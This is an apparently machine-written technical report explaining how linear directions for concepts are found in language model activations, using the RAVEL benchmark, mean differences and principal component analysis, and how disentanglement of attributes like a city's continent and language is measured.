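# Finding linear directions for concepts in language model activations, and measuring how well they are disentangled

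## Activations, directions and what it means to separate two concepts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. While processing a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers that hold the information it has about each word. For "Paris", they hold the information that it names a city, that the city is in Europe, and that people there speak French. One aim of interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, is to find the part of a list that carries a chosen property. This is usually a direction, which is a fixed weighting of the numbers. Researchers use directions to monitor a property or alter it while the model runs, and either use can go wrong if the direction also carries other properties.

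The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses cases like this one. Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", a model continues with "Europe". A researcher replaces part of the model's activations for Paris with the matching part for Tokyo. If the continuation changes to "Asia", the replaced part has something to do with continents. The researcher then makes the same replacement under the prompt "People in Paris speak", hoping that the model still continues with "French". "Japanese" would mean that the replaced part also held language, and perhaps everything else about Tokyo.

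### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two blocks (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's existing vector. If a token starts as (1, 0), attention adds (0.5, 2) and the feed-forward block adds (0.5, −1), the token leaves the layer as (2, 1). This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the sum for the final token into a score for every possible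 next token.

In the rest of this report, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Much of the evidence comes from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 entries. Vectors with two entries are enough to show the geometry.

### Projections, subspaces and changes of coordinates

Take the activation h = (2, 1) and the vector u = (0.6, 0.8). Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, u has length one, and a vector of length one is what "direction" means here. To get the projection of h on u, multiply entry by entry and add:

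u · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The result is a single number, the distance that h extends along u.

All the multiples of u form a line through zero. This line is a simple example of a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. The point (3, 4) is on the line because it equals 5 times u. For the activation (2, 1), which is off the line, the nearest point on the line is (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to u. In 4,096 dimensions, a subspace may combine dozens of directions, but every activation still splits into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) illustrates the ideal case with a plane whose vertical axis represents whether a verb is singular or plural and whose horizontal axis represents which verb it is.

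A second direction, v = (−0.8, 0.6), is perpendicular to the first. The projection of h on v is −1, so the pair (2, −1) describes the same activation in new coordinates. Converting back recovers the original entries exactly, because 2u − v = (2, 1). Raising only the first new coordinate, from 2 to 5, and converting back gives 5u − v = (3.8, 3.4), which changes both original entries.

Huang and colleagues define a featurizer as a map that converts an activation to new coordinates and back. An attribute is a property that has some value for every entity of a type, such as the continent of a city. A feature is the set of new coordinates that a researcher picks to represent one attribute.

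### Reading a concept and changing it

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. "Concept" is a wide word here and covers any property of a text or of the thing it describes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the idea as a sum. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths of the concepts in a text, then

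h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

with one fixed vector aᵢ per concept. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a concept can be read from an activation h, meaning that b · h recovers the concept's strength for some vector b. The second is that a concept can be changed by adding a multiple of the vector a to h, which shifts the model's output as if the concept were stronger. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formally defines the hypothesis in two ways, one connected to reading and the other to changing, and unites them through a special way of measuring angles. Its analysis covers only the model's last layer, but most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle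 layers.

The vector that correctly reads a concept's strength can differ from the one that correctly changes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two concepts, "cat" and "happy". With invented numbers, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat, with both strengths equal to 1, has the activation a_cat + a_happy = (1.6, 0.8). Projecting this on a_cat gives 1.6 instead of 1, because a_happy points partly in the same direction. The vector b_cat = (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, since it is perpendicular to a_happy. But b_cat is bad for changing "cat" alone, because adding it to the activation raises the strength of "cat" from 1 to about 2.56 and lowers that of "happy" from 1 to about 0.06.

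*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) attributes the difference to the kind of object each vector is. If the scale of the first coordinate doubles, the first entry of a vector meant for adding must also double, while the first weight of a vector meant for reading must halve. The two are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers.

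Harder cases occur in trained models, where a direction can predict a property well even though changing the activation along it has no effect on the output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activation values, to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Ordinary least squares gave a close fit on the 8,000 prompts. The team then put the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction into another person's activation, but the predicted decade of birth did not shift to match. The squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while a direction trained on the results of interventions reduced it to 6.4.

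The reason is how least squares sets its weights. Along directions where activations vary independently, each weight equals the direction's covariance with the target divided by the direction's variance. A chance correlation can therefore give an enormous weight to a direction along which activations barely vary. In Llama this was partly overfitting, since the probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it had not seen. But Emneby and colleagues found the same inertness in a toy transformer where the probe still predicted very well on held-out sequences, so testing on fresh data does not reliably catch the problem.

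A probe that partly works can combine directions that affect the model's answers with others that have little effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Removing entries that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of the true/false answers, depending on how many entries were removed. Removing entries that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random entries flipped 1 percent. Over five resamplings, the gap was smaller, with 10.5 percent flipped for the shared entries and 5.9 percent for the probe-only entries, so the probe-only entries seem to have a weak effect rather than none.

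The opposite failure also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models trained to count objects. In their middle layers, the vectors for patches showing an object influenced the count, but a linear probe could read the count from them only weakly. Garg and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. Suppose there are m possible concepts, at most k of which occur in any one text, and an activation stores them as a sum of vectors. A number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover the concepts with some non-linear procedure, but recovering them all with weighted sums takes a number that grows almost as fast as k². If the number of dimensions is between these two, an activation can be made up entirely of concept vectors that can each be added or subtracted, even though no set of weighted sums reads all the concepts accurately.

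So each claim needs its own evidence, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They add that a claim of either kind means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. In one of their examples, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy when classifying pieces as "black" or "white", but 99 percent when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". The survey also lists concepts that no single direction captures, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. These concepts refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction. They are compatible with a weaker form in which a feature may consist of several coordinates, since a circle fits in a two-dimensional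 subspace.

### Neurons and superposition

Using the numbers already in the network would be simpler than finding new coordinates, but few of them seem to represent a single concept. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the values inside the feed-forward block just after its non-linear step. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they take part in representing several unrelated concepts. There is even less reason to expect each entry of the residual stream to have its own meaning, because one could in principle rotate all the stream's vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and have the same model with different numbers in every entry.

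Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When all the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. It stored extra concepts, at smaller angles, when each concept was usually absent. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, an unwanted reading called interference. Interference does little harm when concepts rarely occur together, and a non-linear step that sets small or negative values to zero can filter some of it out.

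High dimensions make the bargain far better. Garg and colleagues give a standard bound on how many random directions can stay nearly perpendicular to one another. With 4,096 dimensions put in, it guarantees nearly 20,000 directions whose projections on one another all stay below 0.1. Relax the limit to 0.15 and the guarantee passes seven billion. Interference adds up, though. The reading of concept i is

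bᵢ · h = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + …

and every term except the i-th is error. Twenty other active concepts at 0.1 each could in the worst case contribute 2, double the reading of a concept at strength 1. Chance signs usually cancel much of this, but a perfectly clean direction for one concept is more than one should expect from a crowded space.

### The mean difference

The cheapest way to estimate a concept's vector is to collect activations for examples with the concept, h⁺, and without it, h⁻, and subtract the averages:

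d = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. If the activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) in the first group and (1, 2) and (1, 0) in the second, the averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so d = (3, 1). *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical use, in which researchers take the average activation for prompts that tell a model to be honest, subtract the average for prompts that tell it to lie, and use the difference as the honesty direction. The method needs labeled examples, unlike principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without labels.

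Given the sum above, the difference d between the two groups' average activations contains each concept's vector multiplied by the gap between its average strengths in the two groups. Concepts with the same average strength in both groups cancel, and the rest remain. If we subtract the average activation for European cities from the average for Asian cities, d contains language, time zone and longitude as well as continent, because these also differ between the groups. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out this contamination by factors that co-occur in the data. Matched pairs reduce it, but what a pair contrasts can still be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck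 of cards.

### Disentanglement

A feature disentangles an attribute if changing the feature's value changes that attribute and leaves the entity's other attributes unchanged. For example, if we replace Paris's value for a disentangled continent feature with Tokyo's, the model's output should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The definition concerns the model's output after an intervention, and it depends on which attributes are tested. A feature that separates continent from language may still be tied to an untested attribute.

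A direction can predict an attribute without isolating it. A classifier with access only to a city's language could sort most European and Asian cities correctly, so its direction would score well as a continent direction. But replacing Paris's value along that direction with Tokyo's may well make the model give Japanese as the language of Paris. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a part-of-speech probe picks up word frequency instead, and adds that later layers may never use the information a probe decodes. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even if intervening on its direction changes other attributes too, or changes nothing. For this reason, Huang and colleagues test features with interchange interventions, which replace one entity's feature value with another's. They measure separately how often the target attribute changes (the Cause score)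 and how often the other attributes stay the same (the Iso score).

A perfect score on both measures may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that places Paris in Asia while keeping it in France must contradict itself. Latitude and longitude are only loosely related, so a model could store them separately. Huang and colleagues include both kinds of pair in the benchmark and do not guarantee that a perfect feature exists for any of them. A low score may mean that the search method failed, or that the model itself does not store the two attributes separately.

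## Preparing the prompts, labels and activations

Finding a direction starts with a table in which each row holds an activation and its label, such as "Asia" for an activation of the word "Tokyo". To build the table, a researcher has to choose the entities, the prompts that mention them, the token and layer at which to record the activation, and the examples to leave out. Mistakes in these choices are hard to spot later, because a direction computed from a badly built table can still predict the labels in that table very well.

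### Entities and prompts

The RAVEL benchmark covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, color, size, texture |
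| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Huang and colleagues included tightly linked pairs of attributes, such as country and continent, loosely related pairs, such as latitude and longitude, and pairs in between, such as time zone and country. A city's time zone makes some countries more likely than others but doesn't determine which one the city is in.

RAVEL has two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt is meant to be completed with an attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some templates start with a completed example ("Toronto is in Canada. Paris is in"), and others imitate the structured records found in the model's training data. An entity prompt is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city but doesn't prompt for any of the six attributes.

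The Wikipedia sentences matter because they vary the text before a name without indicating which attribute the prompt asks about. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation for a name depends only on the name and the text before it. If a hundred templates begin with "Paris", the activation for "Paris" is the same in all of them, whether they ask about continent or language, so they supply only one data point. Putting a solved example first changes the activation but also indicates which attribute comes next, so a direction computed from such prompts could partly represent the question instead of the city.

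*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that reuses RAVEL's country, continent and language tasks. It takes half of its replacement values from Wikipedia sentences and half from prompts about a different attribute. Half of the prompts under intervention are about the target attribute. If the three attributes had equal shares, two thirds of the prompts would be about an attribute that should stay the same, so an intervention with no effect would be right 67 percent of the time. Balancing the prompts lowers that to 50 percent.

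### Keeping only the facts the model gets right

Huang and colleagues ranked the cities and the templates by how often Llama-2-7B answered correctly, and kept the best of each. The model is right 97.1 percent of the time on the remaining 800 cities and 90 templates. For latitude and longitude, they accepted any answer within two degrees. After this filtering, the other four entity types had 400 to 600 entities each, with accuracies between 94.3 and 96.4 percent.

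Restricting the data to correct answers separates failures of interpretation from failures at the task, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. Suppose a model wrongly places Tashkent in Europe. A researcher replaces the continent feature of Paris with that of Tashkent, expects "Asia", and gets "Europe". The researcher can't tell whether the feature has nothing to do with continents or carried over the model's mistake. Li and Tan's team and Mueller's team filter more strictly than RAVEL does, dropping every example in which the model gets either of the two prompts wrong. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), on a community competition that used MIB, also leaves out any model that scores below 75 percent on the task as a whole.

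The 800 cities kept after filtering for the best answers are probably the famous ones, so a direction that works for them may not work for a town that rarely appears in the training data.

Some labels are also wrong because the name refers to more than one thing. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, cleaned RAVEL by merging duplicate entries and removing ambiguous names such as Amsterdam, which is the name of cities in both the Netherlands and the United States.

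### Choosing the token and the layer

Llama-2-7B splits "Paris" into more than one token, the last of which is "is". The model has not processed the full name until that token, so its activation is the first that could contain all the information about Paris. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that early feed-forward blocks add many of an entity's attributes to the activation at its last token, and that attention later extracts the one that answers the prompt. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) lists several other works that locate information about an entity at its last token.

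The last token's activation can leave out information from earlier tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attempts to regenerate an entity's full name from its last-token activation succeeded at most 64 percent of the time, even with the middle layers, which performed better. Losing part of the spelling may matter little for identifying a city's continent, but it could matter for a verb's past tense. Huang and colleagues call using only one token a simplification and expect the best methods to use other tokens as well.

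The right layer varies with the model and the attribute. Of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the best place to intervene on a city's language and settled on layer 14. Models also differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks to recall at the last token of the name. Attention layers and feed-forward blocks both add their output to the residual stream, so recording it avoids having to choose between them. The layer must still be found by trial, using data kept separate from the final test, because if the best of 32 layers is chosen on the test data, its score will be partly due to luck.

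### Scaling the activations

Some entries of an activation vary far more than others, and a method based on finding large variation will give them more weight whether or not they are related to the attribute. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract each entry's training-set average and divide by its standard deviation before running principal component analysis. They convert back to the original scale after an intervention.

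To convert a direction from scaled activations back to the original scale, we multiply each entry by its standard deviation if we want to add the direction to an activation, or divide if we want to read a projection. For example, if two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, the scaled direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 0.4) for adding and (0.06, 1.6) for reading.

### Unseen entities and unseen templates

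RAVEL has two test settings. In the Entity setting, Huang and colleagues randomly assign half of the entities to training, a quarter to development and a quarter to testing, and use the same templates in all three splits. In the Context setting, they divide the templates in the same proportions and use the same entities in all three splits. They train linear probes on layer-7 activations of Llama-2-7B and measure the probes' accuracy on the development data.

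| Attribute | Distinct values in RAVEL | Accuracy on unseen entities | Accuracy on unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| City: country | 158 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| City: time zone | 267 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| City: language | 159 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| City: latitude | 122 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| City: longitude | 317 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Laureate: gender | 4 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Laureate: birth year | 145 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
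| Verb: past tense | 986 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Memorization is enough to produce the high scores in the right-hand column. An activation has 4,096 entries, and there are only 800 cities. As long as the 800 activation vectors are linearly independent, some weighted sum of their entries can fit any values assigned to the cities, even random ones. If the activation for Paris stays roughly the same from one sentence to the next, a probe that has fitted Paris in the training templates will also get it right in new ones. Similarly, a probe can fit the laureates' birth years just by telling the laureates apart, without needing a direction along which people born later lie further out.

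Such a direction may still exist even if accuracy on unseen entities is low. Training on half of the 600 laureates leaves only about two people per birth year, and a guess that is off by one year counts as an error. Every verb has its own past tense, so a classifier trained on other verbs has almost no chance of predicting the right one.

The Context setting is still useful because it can expose a feature that depends on the wording of particular templates. The Entity setting would miss this, since it uses the same templates in training and testing. Neither setting rules out every shortcut. With a random split, most test cities share a country with some training cities, so a probe could reach 0.96 on continent by recognizing a city's country and having learned which continent that country is in. Holding out whole countries would be a harder test.

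Counting prompts instead of entities can also make a dataset look larger than it is. Arad and colleagues report 100,000 examples in MIB's RAVEL training set, but many of them reuse the same cities. Drechsel and Herbold used each unambiguous city once and took equal numbers for the three most common values of each attribute, which left 1,680 cities for continent, 660 for language and 510 for country.

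### Prompts that differ in one concept

Researchers can control much more when a prompt can state the concept directly. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a simple method for emotion. A language model lists 100 subjects, such as "chef" and "teacher", and each goes into two sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Each subject appears equally often with both emotions, so subtracting the average activations for one emotion from those for the other largely cancels out information about the subjects.

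Drechsel and Herbold define such contrasts more generally as one context with two fillings, such as "he" and "she". They point out that the text before the filled word is identical in both versions, so the activations differ only from that word onward. But changing which word the model chooses requires intervening before that word, so a direction estimated at one position has to work at another.

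Cities do not come in pairs that differ in only one attribute. No city, for example, matches Paris in every respect except its continent. Li and colleagues use prompts like "People in San Francisco speak" and "People in Paris speak", which share a template but differ in everything that distinguishes the two cities. Researchers therefore have to average over many cities, and the averages reflect whatever correlations exist between the attributes of real cities.

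Carelessly written pairs have the same problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), which concerns the text encoder of an image generator, gives the example of an age direction estimated from prompts about young women and old men. Moving along this direction changes the pictured person's gender as well as their age. The paper proposes having the language model that writes the pairs balance them.

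### Correlated labels and what balancing can repair

Consider a mean difference between 100 South American and 100 European cities, with invented counts. Of the South American cities, 60 speak Spanish and 40 Portuguese. Of the European ones, 10 speak Spanish, 5 Portuguese and 85 something else. If each language has its own vector, the difference between the averages is

d = a_continent + 0.5 a_Spanish + 0.35 a_Portuguese + …

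where 0.5 is the gap between 60 and 10 percent, and 0.35 the gap between 40 and 5 percent. Adding d to an activation pushes the model toward Spanish and Portuguese as well as toward South America. More cities in the same proportions would only estimate this mixture more precisely.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the harm from an unbalanced dataset by skewing one on purpose. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic. From each set they computed a direction for every concept by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the concept's own average. The directions from the skewed set pointed largely toward the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1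 would mean the same direction). The steering score, which combines how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions, fell from 0.565 with the natural set to 0.306 with the skewed one. Removing the topic's direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic seems to account for the loss. Removing it requires topic labels, which a researcher who has not noticed the skew will not have.

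Balancing the data removes a correlation from the dataset itself. In the example, the mix of languages has to be the same in both classes. One could keep 10 Spanish-speaking and 5 Portuguese-speaking cities on each continent, and both language terms would drop out of d. Equal numbers of South American and European cities are not enough, since the original data already had 100 of each. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on equally large classes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

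But matching on language leaves only 30 of the 200 cities, and all 15 European ones are now in Spain or Portugal. The direction may now reflect something about the Iberian peninsula instead of language. Xenos and colleagues likewise warn that hidden imbalances can remain after explicit balancing, and researchers can only match on properties that someone has labeled. Matching also can't remove some correlations. With few exceptions, such as Russia, all of a country's cities are on one continent, so no selection of cities can give two continents the same mix of countries. And if a model computes a city's language partly from its continent, changing the continent will affect the language no matter how well the data were chosen.

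Uneven frequencies within a single attribute also cause problems. Li and colleagues trained a language feature on RAVEL, and swapping it between cities gave the right answer in only 14.3 percent of held-out cases. Swaps between two English-speaking cities, or between two Spanish-speaking ones, worked about 98 percent of the time. These successes are weak evidence, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should give "English" even if the feature does nothing. A dataset in which a few languages dominate will contain many such pairs. Drechsel and Herbold's equal classes prevent any one language from dominating, but they include only three of RAVEL's 159 languages.

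## Finding candidate directions with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It needs no labels, so a researcher can run it before deciding which attribute to look for. But the directions it finds are also unlabeled, and they may not match any attribute a person would recognize.

### The calculation

We can show how PCA works with the four activations from the mean-difference example, (3, 1), (5, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 0). PCA does not use their group labels.

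1. Subtract the average activation, (2.5, 1.5), from each one. This leaves (0.5, −0.5), (2.5, 1.5), (−1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5).
2. Form the covariance matrix C. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of entries i and j of the centered activations, so the diagonal holds the variances. Here the rows are (2.75, 1.25) and (1.25, 1.25).
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u that C stretches without turning: Cu = λu. The stretching factor λ equals the variance of the activations along u. The eigenvectors are (0.870, 0.493), with λ = 3.458, and (−0.493, 0.870), with λ = 0.542.
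4. Put them in order of variance, largest first. These are the principal components.

The first component is the direction with the most variance, and each later component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In the example, the first component accounts for 3.458 of a total variance of 4, or 86 percent.

The mean difference for these activations was (3, 1). Scaled to length one, it is (0.949, 0.316), which is 11 degrees from the first component. The two directions are similar because the centers of the groups are further apart than the members of either group are from each other. Dividing the same four activations into different groups would change the mean difference but not the first component.

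### A rotation that loses nothing

Let P be the matrix whose columns are all the principal components, and let h̄ be the average activation. The new coordinates z of an activation h, and the way back, are

z = Pᵀ(h − h̄) and h = h̄ + Pz

For example, (5, 3) becomes (2.91, 0.07), and the second formula turns that back into (5, 3). The columns of P are perpendicular and have length one, so P only rotates the activations, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all distances and angles. Huang and colleagues use such a matrix as a featurizer. Reversing the transformation recovers the original activation exactly, apart from rounding, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually introduces some error. They find which of the new coordinates encode an attribute by training a classifier with an L1 penalty, which sets many of its weights to zero.

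PCA is also a standard way to compress data. Keeping only the first k components gives a smaller squared reconstruction error than keeping any other k directions. Dropping the low-variance components is risky for a featurizer, because they may still encode an attribute.

The components also have to be recomputed at each layer, because a concept's direction can change between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked the mean-difference directions of 17 concepts through 29 models. The directions at the first and last layers of the range where a concept forms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. In seven of the models, two estimates at the same layer, each from half of the data, had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Comparing these figures probably overstates the change a little, because Henry measured the 0.97 at layers where the concept is clearest, but noise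 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Three attributes of a city

Suppose that every city is in Asia or Europe and that its people speak either Japanese or French. Suppose also that an activation has three hidden perpendicular axes, written (n, c, l):

- n is the prompt format, +3 for a structured record and −3 for an ordinary sentence.
- c is the continent, +1 for Asia and −1 for Europe.
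- l is the language, +0.5 for Japanese and −0.5 for French.

Each value is equally common. The language is Japanese for 80 percent of the Asian cities and French for 80 percent of the European ones, so the correlation between c and l is 0.6. The format is independent of both.

In a real model, the neurons would not line up with these axes, so a researcher would see only a rotated version of these numbers. PCA would still find the same components, rotated in the same way. The example leaves out dividing each neuron by its standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues do, because that step would change the components. If the neurons matched the three axes, standardizing them would give all three a variance of 1. The first component would then be an equal mixture of continent and language, with a variance of 1.6, and prompt format would come second.

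Without standardization, the covariance matrix has the rows (9, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.3) and (0, 0.3, 0.25). The 0.3 is the correlation times the two standard deviations, 0.6 × 1 × 0.5. The components are as follows.

| Component | Format n | Continent c | Language l | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 87.8% |
| Second | 0 | 0.944 | 0.331 | 1.105 | 10.8% |
| Third | 0 | −0.331 | 0.944 | 0.145 | 1.4% |

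The first component reflects the prompt format, which has nothing to do with cities. The second reflects mostly continent but partly language. Tokyo, with continent c = 1 and language l = 0.5, has coordinates 1.109 and 0.141 on the second and third components, and Paris has −1.109 and −0.141. An Asian city where people speak French has 0.778 and −0.803, so its coordinate on the second component differs from Tokyo's even though both cities are in Asia.

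PCA mixes the continent and language axes because they are correlated, and principal components are always uncorrelated with one another, so the two axes can't both be components. If their correlation were 0, the covariance matrix would be diagonal, and PCA would return the three hidden axes exactly, with variances of 9, 1 and 0.25.

The mean difference also mixes correlated attributes. From European to Asian cities it is (0, 2, 0.6), because c differs by 2 and the average of l rises from −0.3 to +0.3. Scaled to length one, it is (0, 0.958, 0.287), which is 17 degrees from the true continent axis, compared with 19 degrees for the second principal component. The mean difference has two advantages here. It cancels the prompt format, and we already know which concept it is meant to represent, whereas someone using PCA still has to discover that the second component is the relevant one.

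The example also shows the risk in dropping small components. Suppose we keep the first two and discard the third, which holds only 1.4 percent of the variance. The reconstruction of the Asian city where people speak French then has c = 0.73 and l = 0.26, which puts its language on the Japanese side.

### PCA on paired differences

The first principal component captures prompt format because format varies so much from row to row. Subtracting the activations in a matched pair that shares a format, d = h⁺ − h⁻, cancels the format's contribution. The mean of these differences is m. PCA on the differences has two versions, which can give completely different directions.

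The uncentered version skips step 1. Its components are the eigenvectors of the average of ddᵀ over the pairs, which splits into two parts:

average of ddᵀ = cov(d) + mmᵀ

The term cov(d) describes how the differences vary around their mean m, and mmᵀ contributes only along m. If m is large compared with that variation, the first component points almost along m. Randomly switching the order within each pair has the same effect, even if the differences are then centered. Changing the sign of d leaves ddᵀ unchanged, and the average difference becomes roughly zero, so centering removes almost nothing.

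The centered version subtracts the mean difference m from every difference d, which leaves only cov(d). For example, if m = (2, 0) and the noise has variance 0.1 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the uncentered mean squares along the two axes are 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 and 1. The first component is then (1, 0), the direction of the concept. With centering, the mean squares are 0.1 and 1, so the first component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the concept. Skipping the centering does not always help. If m is (0.9, 0), the uncentered mean square along the first axis is only 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91, so the first component is (0, 1) even without centering.

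For the cities, we can pair each Asian city with a random European one in the same prompt format, so that the format cancels when we subtract. The difference in c is always 2, while the difference in l averages 0.6 and has a variance of 0.32. The first component of uncentered PCA has weights of 0.951 on continent and 0.308 on language, another mixture close to the mean difference. Centered PCA gives the language axis alone, because the continent difference is the same in every pair and centering removes it. A researcher who built the pairs to find the continent axis would get the language axis instead.

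### The arbitrary sign

If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, with the same variance. The calculation therefore doesn't determine which end of the component is Asia, and software chooses by a convention unrelated to the concept. To choose the sign, we can project a few labeled examples onto u and reverse u if the cities in Asia have the lower average. With paired differences, the equivalent rule is to reverse u if its dot product with m is negative. This rule fails when u is nearly perpendicular to m, which can happen after centering, so Henry does not treat the centered version as a way to read the concept.

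The sign of u matters when we add u to an activation to push it toward a concept, but not when we replace one activation's projection onto u with another's. Reversing u also reverses the sign of the coefficient that multiplies it, so the projection stays the same.

A wrong sign may partly explain a failure that Nguyen and Leng reported. They added directions for three concepts to the last layer of Llama-2-7B on 15 prompts for which "king" was the most likely next word. The PCA direction for "female" made "queen" less likely relative to "king", and the upper-case direction made "King" less likely. Reversing these two directions would probably have corrected both results. It would not have fixed the third, a French-to-Spanish direction, which should have changed neither comparison but pushed the output toward upper case.

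### PCA against the mean difference

Researchers who have labels or pairs can use either PCA or the mean difference. The mean difference performs better in published comparisons, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the version of PCA.

An early study, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), compared the first principal component of the activations themselves with the mean difference and a random direction. It used 29 grammar tasks built from pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which lead to "is" and "are". Each method had 400 examples for finding one direction. Arora and colleagues then replaced one sentence's projection on that direction with the other's and measured how far the log odds moved toward the other sentence's verb. In the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the average shift over tasks was 2.91 for the mean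 difference, 1.81 for PCA and 0.01 for a random direction. The mean difference also produced a larger shift than PCA in the eight smaller models. PCA does fairly well here, probably because the sentences come from templates with few parts that vary, so the tested feature often accounts for a large share of the variation.

Im and Li (2025) found a much wider gap in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, where they steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their seven datasets contain two-choice questions about behaviors such as refusing requests or seeking wealth. They added a vector at layer 13, chose its multiplier on validation data, and recorded the probability of the answer that shows the behavior. They also subtracted the vector, which should lower that probability. These are the average probabilities over the seven behaviors, in percent.

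| Vector | After adding | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71.1 | 22.6 |
| First component of the differences | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| First component of the activations | 53.0 | 44.8 |
| Weights of a classifier | 56.2 | 33.1 |

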